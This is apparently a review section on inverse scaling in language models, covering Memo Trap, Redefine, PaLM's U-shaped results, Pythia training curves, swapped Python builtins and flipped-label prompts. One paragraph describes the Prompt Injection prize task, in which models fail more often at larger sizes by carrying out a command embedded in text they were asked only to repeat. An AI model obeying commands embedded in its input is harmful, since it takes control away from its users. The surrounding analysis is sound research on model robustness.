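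*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested the link between memorization and errors by giving nine models genuine riddles and altered ones to which the memorized answer no longer applies. It measured memorization by asking each model to continue the original riddle word for word and scoring how closely the output matched. When recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, the odds of solving the genuine version were 1.43 times as high, and the odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. For a model that would otherwise have a 50% chance on each version, this means a 59% chance on the genuine riddle and 43% on the altered one. Greater recall therefore goes with a wider gap between the two. The analysis adjusted for differences in overall accuracy between models, so it is evidence about memorization and not directly about size.

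Even if both links hold, the prompt does not necessarily have less effect on larger models. Suppose that without any instruction, "fonder" is 100 times as likely as "heavy" in a small model, and that the instruction multiplies the odds of "heavy" over "fonder" by 200. "Heavy" is then twice as likely as "fonder". If these numbers are 10,000 and 2,000 in a larger model, the instruction has ten times the effect, but "fonder" is still five times as likely as "heavy". The Memo Trap scores cannot distinguish this case from one in which the instruction has less effect on the larger model, because they do not include the probability of each ending without the instruction.

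McKenzie and colleagues put a fourth winning task, Prompt Injection, in the same category, but it fits less well because the competing answer comes from a second instruction in the prompt and doesn't require a memorized phrase. The model must repeat or capitalize a sentence that contains a command, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves, without carrying out the command. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a better ability to follow instructions can cause this decline.

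They also think it is hard to predict what larger models will do on strong-prior tasks. These models could learn when to trust the prompt over their pretraining, or they could become even more prone to reproducing familiar text.

### Correct answers that a model could copy

Small models may have done well on these tasks because they tend to reuse text from the prompt, not because they followed the instructions. In each example above, the correct answer appears in the prompt and the memorized one does not. "Heavy" is in the instruction, "prios" is in the sentence to repeat, and 4 is the first digit of 462. A model with this tendency would often be right by accident, and it would lose this advantage once it learned how the phrase usually ends.

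The scores of Anthropic's models during training are consistent with this. After about a billion tokens, accuracy on Resisting Correction jumped in most of the models. At around the same point, accuracy on Pattern Match Suppression dropped sharply in all but the smallest model. That task, another prize winner, asks the model to break a repeating pattern such as A, B, A, B at the end. Learning to copy from the prompt would raise accuracy on the first task and lower it on the second. McKenzie and colleagues did not test whether this caused the changes.

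The contest had no default version of Memo Trap, such as one that asks for a quote ending in "fonder", so it did not measure the gap between default and counterfactual performance at any model size.

The gap very probably widened in the families whose Memo Trap accuracy fell. If that accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, for example, default accuracy would also have to fall by 30 points to keep the gap the same. This is unlikely, because models are told to give the familiar ending in the default version, and larger models are better at completing familiar phrases. As long as default accuracy stays level or rises, the gap widens whether measured as a difference, a relative loss or an odds ratio. This conclusion depends on a modest assumption about default scores, which nobody collected.

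### Subtracting the memorized ending

The model's preference without the instruction, which the contest scores leave out, is central to a method that Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, tested on Memo Trap. They ran each phrase through a model with and without the instruction, then combined the model's raw scores for each possible next word, called logits, as follows:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × logit with the instruction − α × logit without it

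For this task they set α to 1, which doubles the effect of the instruction. In the larger-model example above, the phrase alone makes "fonder" 10,000 times as likely as "heavy", and the instruction reduces this to 5 times, a factor of 2,000. The adjustment applies that factor again, making "heavy" 400 times as likely as "fonder".

The models had to write the ending instead of choosing between two options, so guessing would score close to zero. The last column is calculated from the scores.

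| Model | Parameters | Ordinary output | Adjusted output | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 13 billion | 32.5% | 44.5% | 12.0 |
| | 30 billion | 28.4% | 41.0% | 12.6 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 22.5% | 47.3% | 24.8 |
| | 20 billion | 37.1% | 57.3% | 20.2 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 23.8% | 57.1% | 33.3 |
| | 30 billion | 25.8% | 50.6% | 24.8 |
| FLAN-T5 | 3 billion | 69.2% | 72.2% | 3.0 |
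| | 11 billion | 82.0% | 88.7% | 6.7 |

The adjustment raised every score, so on many items the instruction had already moved the probabilities towards the right ending, but not far enough to change the answer. This supports the idea that a memorized phrase can outweigh an instruction even when the instruction has some effect on the model.

The table gives less support to the claim that the problem grows with size. Ordinary accuracy fell from the smaller model to the larger one in OPT but rose in the other three families, and two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend. The scoring also differs. A small model that writes something irrelevant fails when it has to produce the ending, as in the table, but might still pick the right one of the contest's two options.

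Shi and colleagues also tested seven sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and found that the gain from the adjustment grew with size. They take this as a sign that larger models may rely more on prior knowledge. For GPT-Neo and LLaMA, however, the gain is smaller in the larger model. The gain is also an indirect measure of reliance on prior knowledge. If only two endings compete, doubling the instruction's effect corrects a wrong answer only when the instruction already had more than half the effect needed. The gain could therefore grow because the instruction has more effect in larger models, even if the prior is no stronger.

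FLAN-T5, which Google had tuned to follow instructions, did far better than the other models even without the adjustment. Instruction tuning therefore does not always make a model favour familiar text, although the Resisting Correction results might suggest that it does. But FLAN-T5 differs from the other models in more than its tuning, so the table does not show how much the tuning contributed.

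The most recent of these results come from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which ran tasks from the prize on reasoning models and varied how long they reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning caused little decline in performance on these tasks. The experiment did not vary model size, so it does not test whether the contest's trend still holds.

### Accuracy during training

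If larger models fail because they have memorized more, accuracy should also fall as a single model is trained on more text. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested this in *Emergent Inabilities?* using Pythia, a family of eight models from the research group EleutherAI with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They scored copies of each model from eight points in training, starting at 4 billion tokens, on ten of the prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

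This gave 64 scores per task. They used a regression to estimate the effects of parameter count, amount of training text and their interaction. A negative interaction means that more training text lowers accuracy more in larger models, or raises it less. The table gives each effect's t-value, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Values further from zero are stronger evidence of an effect.

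| Task | Parameters | Training text | Interaction | Models that got worse during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 | Larger models declined faster |
| Resisting Correction | 5.13 | 5.63 | −1.89 | Only the 12-billion model |
| Redefine | 0.60 | −0.79 | −1.53 | Apparently the two largest |

On Memo Trap, accuracy fell with model size and with training, and it fell more steeply during training in larger models. All three effects are clearly significant. The strong-prior explanation predicts this pattern, since a larger model memorizes more phrases from the same text.

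On Memo Trap, Anthropic's smaller models improved during training, while its larger models improved and then got worse. A model may first learn to use the instruction and only later learn the famous phrases well enough to complete them as usual despite the instruction. Anthropic's scores begin much earlier in training than Michaelov and Bergen's, which begin at 4 billion tokens, so Michaelov and Bergen could have missed an early rise in Pythia's scores.

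On Resisting Correction, by contrast, the accuracy of the Pythia models generally rose with both parameters and training text. Only the 12-billion-parameter model got worse as training continued, after it had been among the best. Similarly, Michaelov and Bergen note that among Anthropic's models only the largest, with 52 billion parameters, began to decline on this task during training. They suggest that this kind of decline may begin at a larger model size on some tasks than on others. On Redefine, none of the three effects was statistically significant.

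Memo Trap is therefore the only one of these three tasks with a clear decline across the Pythia family. Performance declined in the same way on both versions of TruthfulQA, on Pattern Match Suppression and on a task called Hindsight Neglect. The worked examples in a Hindsight Neglect prompt ask whether a bet was a good decision, and every good bet in them happens to win. The final question then describes a bet whose outcome does not match its expected value. A model can get this question wrong by picking up a spurious pattern from the examples, without having memorized the answer. Michaelov and Bergen conclude that the contest's categories do not cleanly separate the tasks that decline from those that don't. The strong-prior explanation fits Memo Trap well, but it does not predict which other tasks will get worse with scale.

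The t-values probably overstate the certainty of these results, because the eight scores from one training run are not independent. The study also included only one model of each size, and Michaelov and Bergen warn that a model may have quirks that another of the same size would not share. Their largest model is far smaller than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the study cannot show whether the Memo Trap decline continues or reverses at that size.

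## Whether the memorized ending loses its hold at larger scale

The Pythia family, in which Memo Trap accuracy fell with both size and training, stops at 12 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven prize tasks on four sizes of PaLM, the largest of which is far bigger than any Pythia model. Training it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly four and a half times as many as for any model in the contest. Performance fell with size and then rose on six of the tasks, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. It kept getting worse on four and improved with every increase in size on one.

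### PaLM from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters

The table gives PaLM's accuracy on three of the tasks that McKenzie and colleagues attribute to strong priors. Guessing scores 50% on each.

| | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | U-shaped |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Inverse |
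| Training text, in tokens | 40 billion | 780 billion | 780 billion | 780 billion | |

Performance on a task labeled "U-shaped" may recover only partly. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell by almost 24 points and then rose by 9, so the largest model regained about two-fifths of the loss. It still preferred the memorized ending on 60% of the items, more often than chance and more often than the smallest model. Of the six tasks labeled U-shaped, the largest PaLM outscored the smallest on only two, Hindsight Neglect and a task about rounding to significant figures. Wei and colleagues warn that a U-shaped curve does not mean a task is solved.

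The label also involves some judgement. For Prompt Injection, they report losses of 0.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.7 from the smallest model to the largest (lower is better). Performance improved at the last step here too, but they call this task inverse.

Memo Trap has 936 items, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The rise is too large to come from the choice of items, but the fall of 2.5 points between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models could be noise. The evidence for an upturn is therefore one increase in one model's score, and another training run of the same size might have given a different score. GPT-4's low score on Memo Trap is another reason not to assume that scores in other model families turn upwards.

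The downward part of the curve may not be due to model size alone, because the smallest PaLM trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. The first step therefore combines eight times the parameters with almost twenty times the text. Michaelov and Bergen found that more training text lowers Memo Trap accuracy even when size stays fixed, so text may account for much of the drop from 54.6% to 33.5%. The three larger models differ only in their number of parameters. Their Memo Trap scores stay about level and then rise, while their Redefine scores fall by 8 points and then by almost 13. The PaLM results are therefore good evidence that adding parameters can lower Redefine scores, but not that it can lower Memo Trap scores.

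### One worked example and a chain of thought

Wei and colleagues then added one worked example to each prompt. In one version, they drew a different example at random from the dataset for each item. In another, they used the same handwritten example every time. A third version added reasoning steps to the handwritten example, which led the model to write a chain of thought before its answer.

| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
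|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | No example | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| | Random example | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| | Fixed example | 55.1% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| | Fixed example with reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| Redefine | No example | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| | Random example | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| | Fixed example | 69.3% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
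| | Fixed example with reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

Adding one random example to the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy by 18 points on Memo Trap and by 25 on Redefine. The example didn't change the model's parameters, so the model had memorized just as much with it as without it. The model could follow many of the instructions that it failed to follow without an example, much as GPT-4 could add in base 9 once the prompt showed the method.

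The smallest model gained almost nothing from the random example on Memo Trap and lost 7 points on Redefine. Because the example helped the largest model most, performance on Redefine no longer declined with model size. An earlier version of the paper reported that performance still declined with the example, but that result came from an error in the dataset the prize organizers first released.

The chain of thought had a larger effect on Memo Trap. In models with at least 8 billion parameters, it raised scores by 17 to 24 points over the same example without reasoning. The smallest model's 4.5% cannot be compared with the other scores in its column, because in this version the model had to write its answer instead of choosing between two. Wei and colleagues also think a model this small has little capacity for step-by-step reasoning.

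With chain of thought, scores on Redefine rose with model size, but mainly because the smaller models scored lower than before. Only the largest model clearly gained, rising 6 points to 71.4%, the level the smallest model had reached without chain of thought.

The prompt determined which of the two largest models did better on Memo Trap. The 540-billion-parameter model led the 62-billion-parameter model by 9 points without an example and by 14 with a random one, but it trailed by 4 points with the fixed example and by 8 with reasoning. The last increase in size therefore helped only with certain prompts, and the U shape describes PaLM's results with those prompts.

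The handwritten example for Redefine also shows that the task covers more than memorized facts. The model must view a number as text, without computing anything, and give the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9. A model that ignores the instruction would add the numbers, get 1107 and answer 1. That wrong answer comes from a calculation, so a larger model could do worse on such an item because it is better at adding.

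### The distractor account

To explain the U shape, Wei and colleagues suggest that each prize task contains an easier "distractor task" that leads to the wrong answer. In Memo Trap the distractor is to recite the famous phrase, and in Redefine it is to use a symbol's ordinary meaning. Performance then passes through three stages as models grow:

1. The model can do neither task, so it scores about 50%.
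2. It can do the distractor task but not the one in the prompt, so its score drops below 50%.
3. It can do the task in the prompt and ignores the distractor, so its score rises again.

They call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues also describe the first two stages and expect that a third could follow, but they apply the idea to different tasks, such as multiple-choice questions with an added "not".

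Memo Trap fits the three stages reasonably well. The smallest PaLM scores near 50%, the middle two score well below that, and the largest starts to recover. The other two tasks do not begin with the first stage, since a model that could do neither task would not score 71.5% on Redefine or 92.6% on Resisting Correction. A tendency to copy from the prompt explains those scores better, because it would favour the right answer on both Redefine and Resisting Correction.

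The second stage is also hard to find in Redefine, where accuracy is still falling at 540 billion parameters. On this account, the decline would mean that models of this size are only now learning the distractor task, though a much smaller model can learn that π starts with 3. Size more likely changes how much weight a model gives to the ordinary meaning than whether it has learned that meaning.

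One could test this by scoring each model on the distractor task alone, for example by checking whether it completes "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder". Wei and colleagues object that this test would be imperfect because ability at either task may also help with the other. For instance, knowing a famous phrase might make it easier to see where a new ending belongs.

### How recall can grow while accuracy recovers

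The third stage could occur because the memorized ending loses strength in larger models, or because it keeps getting stronger while the instruction gains strength even faster. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that each model has a recall strength r, which pulls it towards "fonder", and an instruction strength i, which pulls it towards whatever ending the prompt asks for. Recall strength is the logarithm of the odds of "fonder" over "heavy" when the model sees only the phrase. Instruction strength is the logarithm of the factor by which the instruction shifts those odds. If accuracy is a logistic function of the difference between the two, then:

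accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(i − r))

This gives 50% when the two strengths are equal. Treating the result as the share of items a model gets right assumes that the strengths vary from item to item around these averages.

The default version of the prompt asks for a quote ending in "fonder". Both strengths then favour the right answer, so i + r replaces i − r. The table includes the score for this version, which Wei and colleagues did not measure.

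| Model | Instruction | Recall | Counterfactual accuracy | Default accuracy | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.3 | 55% | 69% | 14 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 1.8 | 31% | 94% | 63 | 37 |
| Large | 2.2 | 2.6 | 40% | 99% | 59 | about 180 |
| Large, with weaker recall | 1.0 | 1.4 | 40% | 92% | 52 | 16 |

The counterfactual accuracies in the first three rows are close to those of PaLM at 1, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Recall strength grows from each of these rows to the next, but accuracy recovers in the third because instruction strength rises by 1.2 from the second row and recall strength by only 0.8.

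In the last row, recall weakens instead, from 1.8 to 1.4, while the instruction is no stronger than in the medium model. Accuracy is again 40%. It stays at 40% if the same amount is added to both strengths, as with 3.2 and 3.6 or 10.2 and 10.6. Counterfactual accuracy depends only on the difference between the strengths, so PaLM's rise from 31% to 40% cannot show that the pull of the memorized ending has weakened.

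The default score would help to show whether recall has grown or weakened with scale. Both versions of the large model score 40% on the counterfactual task, but the one with stronger recall scores 99% on the default task and the other scores 92%. The gap in points narrows from the medium model to the large one in both cases. The odds ratio in this example equals e^(2r), so it depends only on recall. It rises about fivefold from the medium model to the large one if recall has grown, and falls by more than half if recall has weakened.

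This calculation assumes that the instruction is equally strong in both versions of the task. It would also be hard to do when scores are high, because a model that is 99% accurate makes only about nine errors on 936 items. A more direct method is to measure the odds of each ending with and without the instruction, which are the two quantities that Shi and colleagues' adjustment combines.

### Memo Trap in newer models

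Few later experiments compare model sizes on this task. In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested two sizes of instruction-tuned Llama 3. Over all items, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.4% and the 70-billion-parameter model 66.5%. A 2-point difference could be chance on a set of this size, so nearly nine times the parameters made little or no difference. Both scores are far above PaLM's default scores, but instruction tuning or differences in scoring may explain that.

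They then tried to make the models rely more on the prompt. They switched off retrieval heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier in the text, to get a version that pays less attention to the prompt. They then moved the original model's word probabilities away from that version's. This raised the smaller model's accuracy to 74.9% and the larger one's to 73.7%, so the instruction had influenced both models more than their ordinary answers showed. The larger model gained less, which does not support the idea that larger models rely more on memorized phrases, although the gain measures this reliance only indirectly.

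*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) also uses Memo Trap, testing six untuned models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, but no two are different sizes of the same release. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published Memo Trap scores for several sizes of any model family released in 2025 or 2026.

### Longer reasoning on the prize tasks

The 2025 experiment on test-time compute, the amount of computing a model does while answering, included three newer models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Gema and colleagues asked for different amounts of reasoning on nine of the prize tasks and ran each setting three times. For Claude, they specified a number of tokens and could also switch extended reasoning off. For the OpenAI models, they could only choose low, medium or high. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer.

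| Task | o3 | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Rose | Rose | Fell when reasoning was on, then stayed level |
| Redefine | Roughly level | Roughly level | Rose |
| Resisting Correction | Rose | Rose | Rose |

Gema and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning and extra training expose different weaknesses. This is plausible, but it depends on comparing reasoning models from 2025 with models from 2022 and earlier. The newer models might not do worse as they get larger either, and their developers have not disclosed how large they are.

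The results show that a chain of thought does not reliably stop models from choosing the memorized ending. It raised PaLM's Memo Trap accuracy by a wide margin at every size from 8 billion parameters up, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The same comparison can't be made for o3 and o4-mini, because they always reason to some extent. They improved with longer reasoning, but it is unclear how often they would choose the memorized ending if they answered immediately.

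A separate test in the same paper bears more directly on how familiar text affects reasoning. Gema and colleagues worded trivial counting questions like famous paradoxes and inserted irrelevant puzzle sentences. Claude Opus 4 and the DeepSeek model R1 became less accurate as the researchers increased the amount of reasoning. The o3 model did better when the prompt contained more irrelevant sentences. They think these sentences made the famous paradox harder to recognize, so o3 was less likely to treat an easy question as a deep one. If so, familiar wording can mislead a reasoning model even when the model has not memorized an answer to the question.

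### Two surveys of released models

Two surveys from 2026 looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks, one in text and one in questions about images. Neither changed the conditions of a familiar task. The memorized answer to an ordinary question is usually right, so memorization should normally help a larger model. If larger models do worse, the decline needs another explanation, unless the question resembles a better-known one with a different answer.

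Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 text models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks. On 115 of the questions (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion, with an average lead of 28 points.

That lead comes partly from how Hakim chose the questions. Every chosen question shows a lead by definition, because the scores used to choose the questions were also used to measure the lead. Even if small and large models were equally good at a question, the small ones would score higher nearly half the time by luck. The models gave the same answer to the same prompt every time, but a slightly different wording could have changed which questions they got right. Choosing the questions with one set of scores and measuring the lead with reworded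 prompts would give a fairer estimate.

Hakim attributes the gap to large models writing long answers and introducing mistakes along the way. To test this, he gave seven models the 115 questions again with instructions to answer briefly. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5% and the small models' fell by 3 points, so the gap shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The effect varied greatly between benchmarks.

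| Benchmark | Questions chosen | Small models' lead, ordinary prompt | Small models' lead, brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
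| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |

The large models overtook the small ones on two benchmarks, but those results rest on only 11 and 13 questions. On BoolQ, which supplied the most questions, short answers did not help. Hakim suggests that BoolQ questions need the longer explanation because the model has to combine several sentences of the passage.

Luck in the selection would make the gap shrink under any new prompt, since the chosen questions are ones where the large models did unusually badly the first time. But if luck were the only cause, the small models would probably have lost more than 3 points, so brevity very likely had some effect. The size of that effect is uncertain. Hakim calls the reduction an upper bound because he chose the large models partly for their tendency to write too much. Two of the four, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are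 also smaller than his own minimum for a large model. Testing a new prompt that didn't affect answer length would show how much of the change was due to brevity.

Hakim also argues that memorization is not the cause. Between 89% and 100% of the responses to a question were unique, their lengths varied widely, and most of the wrong answers he examined in three of the benchmarks contained long but faulty reasoning. This is evidence against models reproducing a stored response word for word, but they could still be defaulting to a memorized answer, because two differently worded explanations can end in the same familiar answer. A better test would be to count how often the large models' wrong answers match each other or the answer to a similar well-known question.

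In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on 29,386 questions. The models came from four families and had roughly 1 to 241 billion parameters. They divided the benchmarks into types of question and compared every pair of sizes in a family on each type. A comparison counted as inverse scaling if the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Between the smallest and largest models of the Qwen3-VL, InternVL and Gemma 3 families, it happened in only 9 of 666 comparisons. In the fourth family, Molmo 2, which has only two sizes, it happened in 20 of 222.

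Many of the 375 cases could be due to chance. On the usual one-sided test, 133 of them are statistically significant at the 5% level before any correction for the number of tests. A lead of fewer than five questions cannot be significant on this test, so these 133 are the only significant results among all 10,434 comparisons. They make up 1.3% of the comparisons, but up to 5% could be significant by chance if the models in every pair were equally good. Saxena and colleagues therefore treat the tests as exploratory.

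In the strongest cases, the smaller model's lead is too large to be luck. In a test of detecting forged images, a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model solved 30 questions that the 30-billion version got wrong, and the reverse never happened. But the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so its total size overstates how much computing goes into an answer. Excluding all such models still leaves 193 cases. In one, the 12-billion Gemma 3 model scored 95.1% on questions about particle motion and energy, while the 27-billion model scored 51.2%.

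Differences in training could explain these cases. Models in one family may differ in their training data, their later tuning and the component that processes images, and Saxena and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of parameter count. They also suggest, but do not test, that larger models may be more likely to choose plausible wrong options, which they connect to the memorization hypothesis of McKenzie and colleagues. This explanation is unlikely for one of the most affected question types, in which the model must fit a missing piece into a picture, because the right piece depends on the images, so there is no usual answer to memorize.

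Long answers were not the main cause either, since the models were told to give only an option letter or a concise answer. When Saxena and colleagues asked for a chain of thought instead, the smaller model kept a lead of at least five questions in 96 of the 375 cases, and the lead reversed in 101. As in Hakim's survey, part of this change would be expected from retesting cases chosen for an unusually large lead. The smaller model's own accuracy fell in 251 cases.

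Saxena and colleagues compare their uneven curves to PaLM's U-shaped ones, but their curves for single types of question can be based on very few items. On questions about the mechanics of materials, the eight InternVL models scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%, from smallest to largest. These scores are all multiples of 1/29, which suggests that there were 29 questions and that each score has a standard error of about 9 points. A bend in such a curve is much weaker evidence of a real reversal than PaLM's 9-point rise on the 936 items of Memo Trap.

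## Redefined symbols in code and in labelled examples

In the Redefine task, a sentence in the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, and larger models often did worse. Two studies from 2023 also redefined something familiar, but their results changed with model size in opposite directions. In one, a line of code swapped the names of two Python functions, and larger models in some families favoured the wrong program more strongly. In the other, the prompt contained worked examples with reversed labels, and only large models followed the reversed labels.

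### Swapping two functions in Python

Python's ready-made functions, known as builtins, include `len`, which returns the length of an object, and `print`, which displays a value. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps their names. `print` then returns a length and `len` displays text, so a program must use `len(print(x))` instead of `print(len(x))` to display the length of x. Everything else in the language works as before.

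Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 test items this way. They took functions from 559 public GitHub repositories. Each function had a short description and used at least two builtins, and they picked two of these at random to swap. The prompt contains the line that swaps them, the function's opening line and its description. The right continuation is the function's original body with the two names exchanged throughout, and the wrong one is the original body unchanged. For example, if the prompt swaps `len` and `open`, the right body opens a file with `len(path, 'rb')`.

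The model does not have to write any code. The experimenters calculate the probability that it assigns to each body and count the item as correct if the right body is more probable. They also report a loss, which measures how strongly the model prefers one body to the other:

loss = −ln( P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong)) )

The loss is 0.7 if the two bodies are equally probable, 2.4 if the wrong one is 10 times as probable, and 6.9 if it is 1,000 times as probable. Accuracy on the item is zero in both of the last two cases, although the model is far more confident in its error at 1,000 times than at 10.

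### Growing confidence in the wrong program

Every model scored this way preferred the wrong body on every item. Accuracy was therefore zero at all sizes, and only the loss could show a trend. The table gives the correlation between log model size and log loss. A positive value means larger models preferred the wrong body more strongly.

| Family | Parameters | Number of sizes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
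| GPT-3 | 0.35 to 175 billion | 4 | 0.97 |
| OPT | 0.125 to 13 billion | 6 | 0.94 |
| InstructGPT (GPT-3 tuned on human-written and human-approved answers) | 0.35 to 175 billion | 4 | 0.94 |
| CodeGen-multi (trained on text, then on several programming languages) | 0.35 to 16 billion | 4 | 0.46 |
| CodeGen-mono (CodeGen-multi trained further on Python) | 0.35 to 16 billion | 4 | 0.10 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.08 to 11 billion | 5 | 0.01 |
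| Codex (trained on code) | 12 and 175 billion | 2 | −1.00 |

The Codex correlation is uninformative because it comes from only two model sizes, and any two points give a correlation of 1 or −1. With four sizes, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. GPT-3's is just above that threshold and InstructGPT's is just below it. OPT's is clearly significant because it has six sizes. Correlations also do not show how steep a trend is, so a value of 0.97 could come from a small but steady rise in loss.

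The increase in loss is therefore well supported for two families trained mainly on ordinary text, but not for models trained on code. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use "model size" to mean parameters and training data together, because developers often increase both. As a result, the trend does not separate their effects.

At the same size, the CodeGen mono models, which had extra training on Python, did worse than the multi models they started from. This fits the idea that more exposure to ordinary Python strengthens the familiar usage, but it doesn't explain why the loss hardly changed with size in either version.

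The study did not test the default version, which would have the same functions without the swap line. The models would almost certainly have preferred the original body in that version, since they preferred it even when it was wrong. The gap in accuracy would then be close to 100 points at every size, and only a measure based on odds could show it growing. As with Memo Trap, the rising loss does not show that the prompt had less effect on larger models.

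The models may prefer the wrong body partly because they memorized the particular function, since the repositories were public and fairly popular and their code may have been in the training text. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested less standardized names by swapping functions that a repository or an outside library defined. The four GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong body, and the loss still grew with model size, but the loss was smaller than for builtins. Memorization could affect both tests, so the difference suggests that the fixed meaning of names like `len` adds to the problem.

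### From chat models to reasoning models

The chat models of early 2023 did not report probabilities, so the experimenters showed them both complete programs and asked which was more likely to be correct. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first program would score 50%. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, later ran the same two-choice test on newer models.

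| Model | Year of release | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 3.35% | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Below 4% | – |
| Claude Instant and Claude | 2023 | 10% to 18% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 1.65% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2025 | 2.80% | 14.35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | – | 94.0% (on a tenth of the items) |

Claude did better than Claude Instant, which is probably smaller, while GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5. Neither developer disclosed the models' sizes. Scores this far below 50% show that the models consistently preferred the familiar program.

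An informal exchange with GPT-4 also suggests that misunderstanding the swap line was not the main obstacle. GPT-4 first wrote `print(len(x))`, which was wrong. When asked, it correctly explained that `print` now held the `len` function and `len` held the `print` function. Its next attempt, `len(x)`, was also wrong, but after one more question it wrote `len(print(x))`. Miceli-Barone and colleagues count this exchange as a failure, although the last answer was correct.

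DeepSeek-R1 scored 94%, which shows that a language model can overcome the familiar usage on most items. Asking for a chain of thought is not enough, since it barely changed GPT-4o-mini's score. The other reasoning models tested (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate R1) also did much better than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. Training for long reasoning is a likely cause, but the models differ in many other ways, so the results cannot separate its effect from that of size.

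Narrower training had little effect. Miceli Barone and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini to find inputs on which two similar programs behave differently, and its score on direct answers rose only to 5.35%. The same training left GPT-4.1-nano at 2.5%.

### Examples with reversed labels

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) tests models on redefined labels. A typical prompt shows film reviews, each followed by a label, and ends with a new review for the model to label. The labels are correct in the default version, while in the counterfactual version every positive review is labelled "negative" and vice versa. The prompt contains no explanation of the reversal, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

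The experiment used six tasks with two labels each, including financial sentiment, hate speech and whether two questions are duplicates. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label, and each task had 100 test items. The experimenters raised the share of flipped labels in the examples from 0% to 100%, but always scored the answers against the ordinary labels. A model that is right 80% of the time with correct examples should therefore score 20% if it follows examples whose labels are all flipped. A score well below 50% shows that the model has followed the flipped examples.

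| Family | Parameters | Accuracy on the ordinary labels when every example is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 to 175 billion | Falls to about 50% at the lowest |
| InstructGPT | Undisclosed by OpenAI | Small models change little; text-davinci-002 falls from 90.3% to 22.5% |
| Codex | Undisclosed by OpenAI | The largest model falls well below 50% |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 31% at the lowest |
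| Flan-PaLM (PaLM tuned to follow instructions) | 8, 62 and 540 billion | No model falls below 50% |

As the share of flipped labels rose, small models' scores stayed fairly flat, while large models' scores dropped. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override familiar meanings emerges with scale. At most 77.5% of text-davinci-002's answers matched the flipped labels, so it scored at least 13 points lower on the counterfactual version than on the default one.

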